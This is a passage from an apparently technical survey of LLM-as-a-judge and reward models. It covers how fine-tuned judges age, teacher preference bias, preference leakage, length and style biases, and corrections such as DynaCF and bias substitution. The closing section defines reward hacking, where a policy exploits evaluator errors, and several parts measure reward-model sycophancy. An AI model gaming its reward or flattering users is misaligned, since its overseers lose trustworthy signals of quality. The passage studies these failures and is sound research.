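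Every judge trained on weak models' answers lost accuracy on strong models' answers. Singh and colleagues take this as a failure to generalize, but the untrained base models lost almost as much, an average of 3.5 points (range 2.7 to 4.7) compared with 3.6 for the trained judges. The FutureProof scores may therefore be negative mostly because strong models' errors are harder to spot.

RefreshAdvantage is better evidence that judges go out of date, because it compares two judges on the same pairs. It was positive in all nine cases and averaged 4.1 points. The retrained judges were on average 1.1 points worse on weak answers, which suggests that they gained from training on answers like the ones they judged, rather than from strong answers being better training material in general. A developer who replaces an old judge with a retrained one loses little on old answers. A mismatch between training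 answers and judged answers can also arise within a single reinforcement learning run, as the policy improves and its judge stays the same.

The pattern was weaker on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro. Judges trained on weak answers lost 0.1 to 1.8 points on strong ones, and retraining gained 1.3 to 4.4 points.

### Questions absent from training

Singh and colleagues also compared new answers to training questions with answers to questions the judge had never seen. The difference is

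QuestionGen = Acc(unseen questions) − Acc(seen questions)

Mistral-24B trained with both losses on strong answers had the largest drop. It scored 81.3% on seen questions and 71.1% on unseen ones, for a QuestionGen of −10.2. Unlike the drop on strong answers, this one can't be explained by harder material, since the untrained model scored 37.7% on the seen questions and 38.0% on the unseen ones.

Accuracy fell in 17 of the 18 comparisons on mathematics. The average loss was 2.5 points for plain fine-tuning and 6.0 for the recipes that used DPO. Memorization may explain some of this loss. GPT-4o's rationales for a mathematics problem often state the result, so a judge trained on the bookshop problem might memorize $280 and check a new pair of answers for it. The largest model lost the most, which would also fit this explanation.

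Even so, most of the benefit of training carried over to unseen questions. Mistral-24B's accuracy rose by 43.6 points on seen questions and 33.1 on unseen ones. Singh and colleagues suggest training judges on the questions they are likely to evaluate, which makes sense for a fixed test set. But a judge's accuracy on its training questions will overstate how well it handles new ones.

### Retraining or continuing

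Developers can retrain a judge from scratch or train the existing one further. Singh and colleagues tried further training with DPO, giving each judge that had learned from weak answers one more pass through the strong ones. These are the results on strong answers to unseen questions:

| Base model | Weak answers only | Weak, then strong | Strong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
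| Ministral-8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

On these figures, retraining from scratch still has an advantage of 4.3 points for Ministral-8B and 3.7 for Mistral-24B, although the paper's text claims that the advantage largely disappears for both. Both models also got slightly worse on weak answers after continual training, so it didn't clearly preserve their old skills either. The comparison isn't quite fair to continual training, which used about 1,000 steps, while a full run took 2,800.

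Further training looks more promising for teaching a judge a new task. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues trained FARE-20B on another 15,000 pairs of programs, and its accuracy at judging the quality of software test cases rose by 10.5 points. Before this training, FARE-20B was already 11.7 points ahead of its starting model on that task. The larger gpt-oss-120B reached only 32%.

### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger judge

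Instead of updating a judge, developers can use it only for the cases it handles well. In Huang and colleagues' cascade, a fine-tuned judge gives its verdict first, and GPT-4 judges again where the first judge is least confident. They measure confidence by the average entropy of the judge's token probabilities:

H = −(1/T) Σ_t Σ_v p_t(v) log p_t(v)

Here p_t(v) is the probability of token v at position t, and T is the length of the judgment. H is low when the model is nearly certain of each token. The researchers subtract the base model's entropy on the same judgment, because a large drop in entropy after fine-tuning suggests that the case resembles the training data.

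When half the cases went to GPT-4, JudgeLM's average accuracy over four test sets rose from 69.7% to 77.5%, and Auto-J's rose from 69.1% to 77.2%. GPT-4 alone scored 78.9%, so the cascade came close at half the API cost. Sending a random half to GPT-4 should already raise either judge to about 74%, so choosing cases by confidence added roughly three points.

A judge can also be confidently wrong about unfamiliar material. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, therefore measure how far a pair lies from the training data instead of how close the decision is. They trained a scoring model on 6,766 human-labelled pairs. For each new pair, it gives a preference score and an uncertainty

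u = √(1 + λ φᵀΣφ)

where φ is a list of numbers that represents the pair, Σ is small in directions that the training data covers well, and λ sets the scale. A pair unlike anything in the training data gets a high u, even if the model strongly prefers one answer. Pairs above a threshold go to DeepSeek-R1, acting as a prompted judge. The figures are accuracies on RM-Bench.

| Share sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
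|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Accuracy improved most in mathematics, from 59.5% to 83.5%, and code, from 54.2% to 78.3%, when 44.1% of pairs were sent to R1. But that setting took 53% of the time R1 needed for the whole benchmark, partly because the uncertain pairs were harder and took longer to judge. It was still six points less accurate than R1 alone.

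## Preference for the teacher's own answers

A teacher that favours its own answers can pass this preference on to the judge it trains. Many datasets for training judges contain both answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4's judgments of them. If GPT-4 overrates its own answers, some of its verdicts will wrongly favour them, and its rationales will praise qualities typical of them. A judge fine-tuned on these judgments may learn to prefer GPT-4's answers, even though the judge is a different model.

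Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, call this teacher preference bias. They define it on pairs with one answer by the teacher and one by an unrelated model, as a large gap between two probabilities:

P(judge picks the teacher's answer) ≫ P(teacher's answer is better)

Suppose GPT-4 judges pairs that include one of its own answers. Its answer is better in 60% of the pairs, but it picks that answer in 70%. A judge that learns to copy these verdicts also picks GPT-4's answer in 70% of the pairs, which is 10 points too often.

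In one published training example, GPT-4's feedback emphasizes informativeness, citations and depth of reasoning, all typical of its own answers. In another example, a judge trained on such feedback rewards an answer for vividness and depth of knowledge but overlooks that it is off topic. Because the rationale accounts for nearly all of the fine-tuning loss, training teaches the judge to apply these criteria far more than to choose a letter.

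### One base model, two teachers

To test for the bias, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on GPT-4's judgments of 3,400 pairs from Auto-J's training data. They then had GPT-3.5 judge the same pairs and trained a second judge on its judgments. They repeated this with 2,000 pairs from Preference Collection, a dataset made for Prometheus 2.

The main test was a filtered version of OffsetBias in which GPT-4 wrote every worse answer and other models wrote the better ones. The dataset's developers had prompted GPT-4 to go off topic, make factual errors or leave things out. The MT-Bench and Arena-Human columns show agreement with human votes.

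| Training pairs | Teacher | MT-Bench | Arena-Human | OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-J | GPT-3.5 | 69.5% | 56.5% | 26.9% |
| Auto-J | GPT-4 | 70.0% | 58.3% | 18.2% |
| Preference Collection | GPT-3.5 | 68.1% | 53.8% | 31.4% |
| Preference Collection | GPT-4 | 73.4% | 58.5% | 25.3% |

The judges taught by GPT-4 agreed with people at least as well as those taught by GPT-3.5, but did 6 to 9 points worse when the bad answer came from GPT-4. An ordinary accuracy test would therefore have favoured the more biased judges.

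GPT-4's answer is never the better one in this version of OffsetBias, so the gap in the definition equals the judge's error rate. For the Auto-J pairs, the gap is 81.8 points with GPT-4 as teacher and 73.1 with GPT-3.5. Random guessing would give 50, and the untrained Mistral model already had a gap of 67.8, so most of the failure on this test existed before training with GPT-4 as teacher.

### Labels or rationales

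Liu and colleagues suspected that both the verdicts and the rationales carry the bias. To isolate the rationales, they trained again using only the pairs on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had given the same verdict. These are the OffsetBias results:

| Training pairs | Taught by GPT-3.5 | Taught by GPT-4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-J, all | 26.9% | 18.2% | 8.7 points |
| Auto-J, same verdict | 23.0% | 18.0% | 5.0 points |
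| Preference Collection, all | 31.4% | 25.3% | 6.1 points |
| Preference Collection, same verdict | 32.0% | 24.7% | 7.3 points |

They report that the difference was smaller with matching verdicts, and conclude that both verdicts and rationales contribute. But the difference shrank only for the Auto-J pairs and grew for Preference Collection. Even for Auto-J, it shrank because the judge taught by GPT-3.5 got worse. The judge taught by GPT-4, which should have improved without the disputed verdicts, stayed about the same.

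These results suggest that rationales can transmit the preference, but the results are weak evidence that verdicts do. Some of the matching verdicts may also be biased, since GPT-3.5 could share GPT-4's preferences. Huang and colleagues list human preferences as the source of Auto-J's verdicts. If that is right, those verdicts may have contained little of GPT-4's self-preference to transmit.

The experiment also can't separate a preference for GPT-4's answers from a general preference for polished ones, because OffsetBias has no equally polished bad answers from another model. If judges prefer their own teacher's answers, the judge taught by GPT-3.5 should do worse than the other judge on bad answers written by GPT-3.5.

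The preference could also arise because GPT-4's answers were often better than those of the other models in the training data. Even a judge trained on accurate verdicts could then learn that answers in GPT-4's style usually win. Liu and colleagues also compared their judges with human votes on ordinary MT-Bench pairs. This avoids deliberately bad answers but doesn't show where a preference came from. Training a third judge on human verdicts and rationales for the same pairs would help identify the source.

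### A three-stage repair

Their remedy, AGDe-Judge, adds a cheaper assistant model that has no special preference for GPT-4's answers. They tried GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B in this role.

The first stage filters the verdicts. The assistant judges the training pairs, and the researchers use DPO to train a Llama-2-7B model to prefer the winning answers in 1,000 pairs on which the assistant agrees with GPT-4. This produces an implicit reward model, the kind that Razin and colleagues found to depend heavily on wording. For every training example, the researchers then calculate the margin by which this model prefers the answer the verdict favours. If DPO raised that answer's log-probability by 4 and lowered the other's by 3, the margin is 7. They drop examples with a margin below 5.

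In the second stage, the assistant lists severe flaws in both answers and rewrites GPT-4's feedback to account for them. The third stage is ordinary fine-tuning on the result. The table gives each judge's average over six standard benchmarks, calculated from the published scores, and its accuracy on OffsetBias. All the trained judges used Auto-J's pairs.

| Judge | Standard benchmarks | OffsetBias |
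|---|---|---|
| Untrained Mistral-7B | 61.8% | 32.2% |
| Taught by GPT-4 | 74.4% | 18.2% |
| Taught by GPT-3.5 | 74.7% | 26.9% |
| Taught by Qwen2.5-7B | 75.0% | 36.0% |
| AGDe-Judge, GPT-3.5 as assistant | 77.1% | 39.1% |
| AGDe-Judge, Qwen2.5-7B as assistant | 77.1% | 37.3% |

The repair more than doubled accuracy on OffsetBias without lowering average accuracy elsewhere, but even the best version preferred GPT-4's bad answer in 61% of pairs. With Qwen as the assistant, the repaired judge was only 1.3 points more accurate on OffsetBias than a judge that learned from Qwen alone. A developer concerned only with this bias could get most of the benefit by changing teachers.

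With GPT-3.5 as the assistant, filtering alone reached 27.4% on OffsetBias and rewriting the feedback alone reached 33.5%, which again suggests that the rationales matter more. When the assistant only rephrased GPT-4's feedback without looking for flaws, accuracy was 32.0%. Accuracy also varied with the margin threshold, from 27.7% at 0 to 39.1% at 5 and 23.9% at 10, where Liu and colleagues say too few examples remained. They seem to have chosen 5 using the same benchmarks on which they report results, so 39.1% may be slightly optimistic.

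### Preference leakage

A related problem arises when the model under evaluation, rather than the judge, learned from a teacher. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on answers written by GPT-4o, then asks GPT-4o whether the chatbot beats a rival. The chatbot has picked up some of GPT-4o's style, so GPT-4o may overrate it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, named this effect and distinguish three relations between the judge and the model that wrote the training data:

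- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, through fine-tuning or through training on its output.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

By this definition, a judge fine-tuned on GPT-4's judgments inherits from GPT-4, so it might favour any chatbot trained on GPT-4's answers. Li and colleagues didn't test this case. In their inheritance experiments, the model that wrote the training data was instead a descendant of the judge.

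In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model (the student) on each set of answers. Pairs of students then answered questions from the public benchmarks Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, and the models that had taught them judged their answers.

Write W(i, j) for the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i, and A(i, j) for the average of W(i, i) and W(i, j). The preference leakage score is

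½ × [ (W(i, i) − A(i, j)) / A(i, j) + (W(j, j) − A(j, i)) / A(j, i) ]

In one comparison on AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o gave its own student a win rate of 55.1%, while Gemini gave that student 36.8%. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above the average of the two, 45.95%. Gemini gave its own student 63.2%, while GPT-4o gave that student 44.9%, so Gemini's figure is 16.9% above the average for that student. The score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, which is 18.4%.

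Without ties, the formula simplifies to D / (4A(1 − A)), where D is the difference between the two judges' win rates for a student and A is their average. For evenly matched students, the score equals D, but at an average win rate of 90% it is 2.8 times D. Scores are therefore comparable only between similarly matched pairs. The score also combines both judges' preferences, so it can't show which judge is biased.

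These are the average scores over the two benchmarks, including a later test with Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Judges and their students | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
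| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

Leakage was substantial in four of the six combinations and close to zero in the other two. The three highest scores all involved Gemini. Gemini also had the strongest bias towards its own student on 100 questions that people judged too.

Li and colleagues tested the other relations with Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. The score was 19% to 22% for inheritance, 8.9% for judges from the same series as the teachers (GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro), and 2.8% for judges from older series. The older judges were also weaker, which may explain part of the drop from 8.9% to 2.8%.

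The score also depended on the training method. It fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the teachers supplied only verdicts on pairs of answers and the students learned from these with DPO. This suggests that the preference comes mainly from the teacher's text. In a separate test, rewriting the students' answers to remove their style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting cut it to 9.8%. However, any rewriting by a single model makes answers more alike, so neither drop can be attributed entirely to the feature removed.

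The judges mostly failed to recognize their own students' answers, with accuracies between 30% and 53% on yes-or-no or two-way questions. A small trained classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. The students' answers evidently contain traces of their teachers, but a judge can favour these traces without being able to identify their source. Telling the judge to be impartial didn't reduce the bias.

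### Teachers of 2026

No one appears to have published a repeat of the two-teacher experiment with a 2026 teacher. But more recent work tests whether current models favour answers from their own model families, which is the first step of the mechanism.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how to separate favouritism from quality, though it used older open models. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from judges in other families, a family effect of 7.6 points. The Qwen judge gave other families' answers 46.0% support, a gap of 16 points that also reflects differences in answer quality. Across four families, the family effect ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

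Familiarity may explain part of this effect. The judges assigned about twice the probability per token to text from their own family, and controlling for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. If familiarity is a cause, training a judge on GPT-4's rationales could make it prefer GPT-4's answers even when every verdict it trains on is correct, because the training makes GPT-4's style more predictable to it.

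The evidence on newer models is mixed. In *UXBench* (2026), GPT-5.2 gave GPT models win rates of 76% to 83% against strong rivals, and Gemini 3.1 Pro picked its own answers at least 74% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7, however, underrated Claude's answers. These win rates partly reflect the quality of the answers. *ProactBench* (2026) offers a better comparison because it changes the judge. On one measure, GPT-5.5 led the second-best model by 25.5 points with GPT-5.4 as judge, but by only 8.2 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 5.0 with Kimi K2.6.

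In *VoxMem* (2026), by contrast, a Gemini judge favoured Gemini models by just 0.88 points, and the two judges agreed on 98% of verdicts. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports no consistent family advantage for GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1. Any preference a current teacher might pass on therefore seems to depend on both the model and the task.

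*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing preference leakage with current models. The researchers trained two small models to coach dental hygiene students, using up to 3,800 examples written by Claude Sonnet 5. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then scored the coaching. If Claude favoured models trained on Claude's text, its scores should have risen relative to GPT's as the training set grew. None of the seven measures showed this rise in both small models.

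This is weak evidence against leakage. Even the smallest training set had 1,000 examples, which may be enough to teach Claude's style, so adding more might not increase the bias. GPT-6.1 Sol was also unusually strict on several measures, which makes it a poor control. Every model in the study learned from Claude, so the study could not test whether the two judges would disagree about a model that learned from GPT.

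## Length, style and other surface features

A judge can favour long or polished answers whichever model wrote them. Such answers often get better labels in the training data too, which is partly justified because a careful answer tends to need more words than a careless one. The bias becomes a problem when the judge learns to reward length or polish regardless of quality.

### How a correlate becomes a cause

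Suppose a developer trains a scalar reward model on 100 pairs of answers, and the better answer is longer in 80 of them. The model can use two clues, the answers' relative length and a rough check of their content. The content check identifies the better answer 90% of the time, whether or not that answer is longer.

| | Check points to the better answer | Check points to the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
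| Better answer is longer | 72 | 8 |
| Better answer is shorter | 18 | 2 |

Each clue adds to the reward of the answer it points to. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the amount added is the logarithm of the clue's odds of being right, so length adds ln(80/20) = 1.39 and the check adds ln(90/10) = 2.20. If someone pads one of two equally good answers with repeated sentences, its reward becomes 1.39 higher than the other's, even though length was only correlated with quality in the labels.

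On harder questions the check might be right only 70% of the time. It then adds ln(70/30) = 0.85, which is less than length adds, so length determines the result for every pair where the two clues conflict.

| | Check right 90% of the time | Check right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on pairs like the training data | 90% | 80% |
| Accuracy when the worse answer is always longer | 90% | 0% |

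The second model's verdicts depend only on length, yet it scores fairly well on an ordinary test. It does far worse than guessing on the reversed test.

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the preferred answer was longer in 82% of pairs built from the answers of a strong and a weak Qwen3 model. The figure was only 55% for a dataset built with Olmo 2 models, but features such as bold type and heading marks still made the preferred and rejected answers easy to tell apart. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks and exclamation marks among the features that reward models can pick up.

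### Early judges and answers that only look better

The instruction-following benchmark LLMBar has one set of natural pairs and four adversarial sets in which the wrong answer looks better, for example because it is more fluent or longer. Huang and colleagues ran their four judges from 2023 on all five sets.

| Judge | Natural | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | 62.0% | 23.1% | 26.1% | 46.8% | 28.3% |
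| PandaLM | 59.0% | 16.5% | 21.7% | 42.6% | 26.1% |
| Auto-J | 70.0% | 20.9% | 21.7% | 46.8% | 23.9% |
| Prometheus | 53.0% | 22.4% | 17.4% | 27.7% | 32.6% |
| DeBERTa classifier | 62.0% | 26.9% | 42.4% | 55.3% | 34.8% |
| GPT-4, prompted | 93.5% | 64.2% | 76.6% | 76.6% | 75.0% |

On the Neighbor set, the fine-tuned judges scored 16.5% to 23.1%, and GPT-4 scored 64.2%. PandaLM's many ties may explain part of the gap. But a judge that couldn't tell the answers apart would score about 50%, so these judges were probably following cues that pointed to the wrong answer. GPT-4 was affected too, scoring 29 points lower on Neighbor than on the natural pairs.

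Huang and colleagues suggest that the bias may come from the base model's language training. A model that has learned to write fluent, wordy text may also prefer such text when it judges. Their evidence is that DeBERTa, which isn't trained to write, beat all four fine-tuned judges on every adversarial set.

This is thin support, because DeBERTa led on Neighbor by only four points and still scored far below chance. It also differs from the other judges in size and in being a classifier. The researchers trained a Vicuna classifier for another experiment, and that classifier would have been a useful control because it had the language training but wrote no judgments. Their LLMBar results don't include it. GPT-4 learned to write text too, and it did best. Prompted models differ in the direction of their length bias. In *Judging the Judges*, Llama preferred padded answers, Claude preferred the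 shorter versions, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral.

### Five faults in five reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tests whether newer reward models still have such biases. Three of the five models tested are from Skywork's second series, one is from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth is an older model built on DeBERTa. All five are scalar, so the results don't directly cover generative reward models.

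To test the effect of length, the researchers compared a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem with two correct ones, a concise one of about 171 words and a padded one of about 477. A model that judges answers by correctness should choose the correct answer equally often in both cases. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but usually chose it when it was padded. Padding made the four newer models more likely to choose the wrong answer. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

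These results also count against the explanation from language training. The model with the classic length bias had a base model that doesn't generate text, while those built on ordinary language models penalized length.

The test for overconfidence put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer. A hedged wrong answer should beat a confident wrong one, but all five models preferred the confident one. Hedging the correct answer also lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

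Scalar models have no position bias between two answers, but they can still react to order within a prompt. When the correct option was moved around in a multiple-choice list, all five models tested favoured some positions over others.

The sycophancy test used only questions that a reward model could answer and had the user suggest a wrong answer. The reward models then preferred the user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. The last test compared rewards with how typical a text was of each of ten language models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models, which could lead a reward model to favour a teacher's style.

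The correction that Fein and colleagues tried removes one direction from the reward model's internal state. For length, they average the internal states for padded answers, subtract the average for concise ones, and scale the difference to length 1. With p for this direction and h for an answer's internal state, the corrected state is

h′ = h − (p · h) p

and the reward model's output layer then scores h′ as usual. If p · h is 2 for a padded answer and each unit along p adds 0.5 to the reward, the correction takes away 1.

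| Fault | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|
| Length | Much smaller gap between padded and concise answers |
| Overconfidence | Smaller in all five models |
| Answer order | Smaller in three models |
| Sycophancy | Less agreement with wrong users, but at the cost of agreement with right ones or other losses |
| Model-specific style | No simple fix, because style is entangled with content |

The method works less well on sycophancy because agreeing with a user is often correct, so the direction for agreement also carries useful information. Confidence has a milder version of this problem. One test used answers with a stated confidence level and measured the correlation between the level a model preferred and correctness. A full-strength correction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork's Qwen3-8B model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork's Llama model. At half strength,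 the Llama model's correlation was unchanged.

The length correction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers call this non-inferior, but their margin allowed a drop of five points, about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard. In a more practical test, each reward model chose the best of 64 solutions to mathematics problems. The correction almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length among solutions to the same problem, and accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

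### Testing generative judges directly

JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark from *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026), is a better source for generative judges. It is built from human-labelled pairs of answers. For each surface feature, a language model removes the feature from the better answer and adds it to the worse one. In one example, the judge chooses between the plain statement that 0.9 is greater than 0.11 and "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9." A stronger model then checks that the better answer is still better. The bias rate is the share of correct verdicts that become wrong after the change, so lower is better.

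| Judge | Type | Length | Formatting | Assertiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Prompted | 11.2% | 22.1% | 5.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Prompted | 22.5% | 17.6% | 11.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Prompted | 36.2% | 42.2% | 23.3% |
| JudgeLM-7B | Fine-tuned | 59.1% | 35.9% | 26.3% |
| Auto-J-13B | Fine-tuned | 73.8% | 61.9% | 45.5% |
| Prometheus 2, 7B | Fine-tuned | 51.2% | 53.2% | 68.4% |
| Selene 1 Mini, 8B | Fine-tuned | 23.9% | 47.9% | 43.8% |
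| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | Scalar | 15.5% | 20.4% | 6.3% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | Scalar | 38.2% | 35.2% | 20.7% |

Fine-tuned generative judges react to length, formatting and a confident tone. Zhou and colleagues say current fine-tuning may encourage this, but they didn't compare the four judges with their base models. Selene, the newest of the four, was less sensitive to length than the prompted Qwen2.5-7B but more sensitive to tone.

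The rates also include some noise. Across all the biases tested, Claude changed 384 right verdicts to wrong ones, but it also changed 291 wrong verdicts to right ones, which a bias towards the added features wouldn't produce. Auto-J's changes were much more one-sided, with 1,149 from right to wrong and 201 from wrong to right. JudgeLM was right on only 53% of the original pairs, so many of its correct verdicts may have been guesses that could change for any reason.

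The two scalar models in the table were both built on Llama 3.1 8B and were both about 83% accurate on the original pairs, but one was more than twice as sensitive to length as the other. Training data and method evidently affect length sensitivity a great deal, whatever preferences the base model starts with.

JudgeBiasBench always lengthens the worse answer, so it can detect a bias toward longer answers but not the bias against them that Fein and colleagues found. It also didn't include newer reasoning judges such as J1 or RM-R1. The results for DeepSeek-R1 suggest that reasoning reduces the bias toward longer answers but doesn't remove it.

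### Counterfactual training

Training can also correct for surface features. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses counterfactuals to decide how much each training pair should count. A counterfactual is a version of an answer with the same content but different surface features, so comparing it with the original shows how much of the reward depends on those features.

Before training, simple rules make plainer versions of each preferred answer by removing features such as formatting, filler and stock phrases. During training, the current reward model scores the original and the plainer versions. Let m be the margin by which the preferred answer beats the rejected one, and m_k the margin when plainer version k takes its place. The pair's sensitivity is

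s = average of |m − m_k| + μ × (share of versions with m_k below 0)

where μ sets an extra penalty for versions that lose to the rejected answer. The pair's ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is then multiplied by

w = max(0.1, 1 − s)

Suppose the original margin is 1.2 and two plainer versions have margins of 0.9 and 0.3. The changes are 0.3 and 0.9, so s is 0.6 and the pair counts for 0.4 of its usual weight. The plainer versions serve only to measure sensitivity and are not training examples.

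The effect on the invented dataset is easy to work out if μ is 0. Let a be what length adds to the reward. When the better answer is the longer one, removing its extra length changes the margin by a, so the pair gets a weight of 1 − a. When the better answer is the shorter one, there is nothing to remove and the pair keeps its full weight. Training settles where

a = ln(80(1 − a) / 20)

which gives a of about 0.56 instead of 1.39. That is now less than the 0.85 from the weaker check, so the check decides when the clues disagree. Accuracy on the reversed test rises from 0% to 70%, but accuracy on pairs like the training data falls from 80% to 70%. A correction can therefore look harmful on an ordinary test set that shares the training data's bias.

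Liu and colleagues trained scalar models on HelpSteer3 and tested them on RM-Bench. In the benchmark's hard part, the worse answer has the more elaborate style.

| Model and training | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4% | 78.0% | 54.4% |

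The gains came where style was misleading, with almost no loss elsewhere, though even 50% is no better than guessing. Calculating the weights only once, before training, reduced the 4B model's score on hard pairs to 38.5%, below that of ordinary training. An untrained reward model hasn't learned any shortcuts yet, so its sensitivities are little help in predicting which pairs will lead it to learn them.

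The method depends on its rules removing style but not content, and a rule that cuts filler may sometimes also cut a useful explanation. It also changes only the preferred answers. It has not been tested on generative judges, although the same calculation could use the token probabilities of their verdicts.

### When one bias replaces another

Removing a bias from a reward model doesn't guarantee that a policy trained on it will improve. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that the policy may shift to another feature the reward model also favours.

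Suppose a reward model gives 12 to a careful 200-token answer that expresses some doubt, and 10 to a blunt 120-token answer that sounds certain. A developer who wants shorter answers subtracts 4 points per 100 tokens. The careful answer now gets 12 − 8 = 4 and the blunt one gets 10 − 4.8 = 5.2. Training will therefore favour confident answers, although the penalty depends only on length.

The formal condition compares two policies, π trained on the original reward and π′ trained on the corrected one. For each surface feature φ_j, such as length or stated confidence, the shift is

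Δ_j = average φ_j under π′ − average φ_j under π

and ΔJ is the same difference for the true reward, meaning the quality that the developer actually wants. Only spurious features count, which are those that give no further information about the true reward once the prompt and the other features are known. Bias substitution occurs when Δ_j isn't zero for at least one spurious feature other than the corrected one, and ΔJ is zero or negative. The other combinations have names too:

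| True reward | No other spurious feature shifts | Another spurious feature shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution |

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct using GRPO, with rewards from the Skywork V2 Llama model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens and ran each setting four times.

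| | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, and sycophancy didn't change significantly. Without the penalty, training left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused both changes. The results meet the formal condition if TriviaQA accuracy stands in for the true reward. But the condition doesn't require the rise in confidence to have caused the drop in accuracy, and a 4-point rise seems small next to a 15-point drop. Shorter answers may also have left the model less room to recall or work out facts, which would make part of the drop an overcorrection.

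An ordinary benchmark can't rule out substitution, because it scores a fixed set of answers and training moves the policy towards different ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same reward model with the same correction can produce a success, a contaminated success, a substitution or an overcorrection, depending only on the initial policy. The benchmark results are identical in all four cases, even if the benchmark includes the true reward of every answer. Measuring the features and the true reward on the trained policies' own answers distinguishes the cases, but would still miss a shift in any feature that wasn't chosen for measurement.

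In their retest, an earlier length correction cut the average correlation between reward and length across all the answers in a test set from 0.316 to 0.037. But a policy learns from differences between answers to the same prompt, and in that comparison the correction left all four newer reward models favouring shorter answers, three of them with a stronger correlation than before. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, describes a similar problem with generative reward models. Corrections made before reinforcement learning often failed to prevent length bias during training, so the developers monitored length throughout and recalibrated the reward model when needed.

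Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. They recommend using the corrected reward to train, or select answers from, at least two different starting policies, and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

A newer method, *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), adjusts a scalar reward model's output layer to correct for several features at once, choosing the features separately for each dataset. Across five reward models, it raised average accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs from 52.5% to 60.8%, compared with 58.7% for correcting only one feature. The researchers also trained policies on one of the corrected models. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the policies' answers as less needlessly long and less sycophantic, with similar quality. These checks didn't cover confidence, which shifted in the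 GRPO experiment.

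## Trained evaluators as the reward in reinforcement learning

In an accuracy test, an evaluator judges a fixed set of answers. In reinforcement learning, the evaluator's scores change which answers it sees next, because the policy produces more of whatever scored well. If the evaluator mistakenly scores some bad answers well, the policy will produce more of those too. This is reward hacking, in which a policy gains reward without improving in the way its developers wanted.

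The problem also occurs outside research experiments. MiniMax had to recalibrate the generative reward models it used to train M1 in 2025. DeepSeek's researchers published DeepSeek-GRM the same year, but that doesn't show that DeepSeek trained its released models with it.

### How training amplifies a rare error

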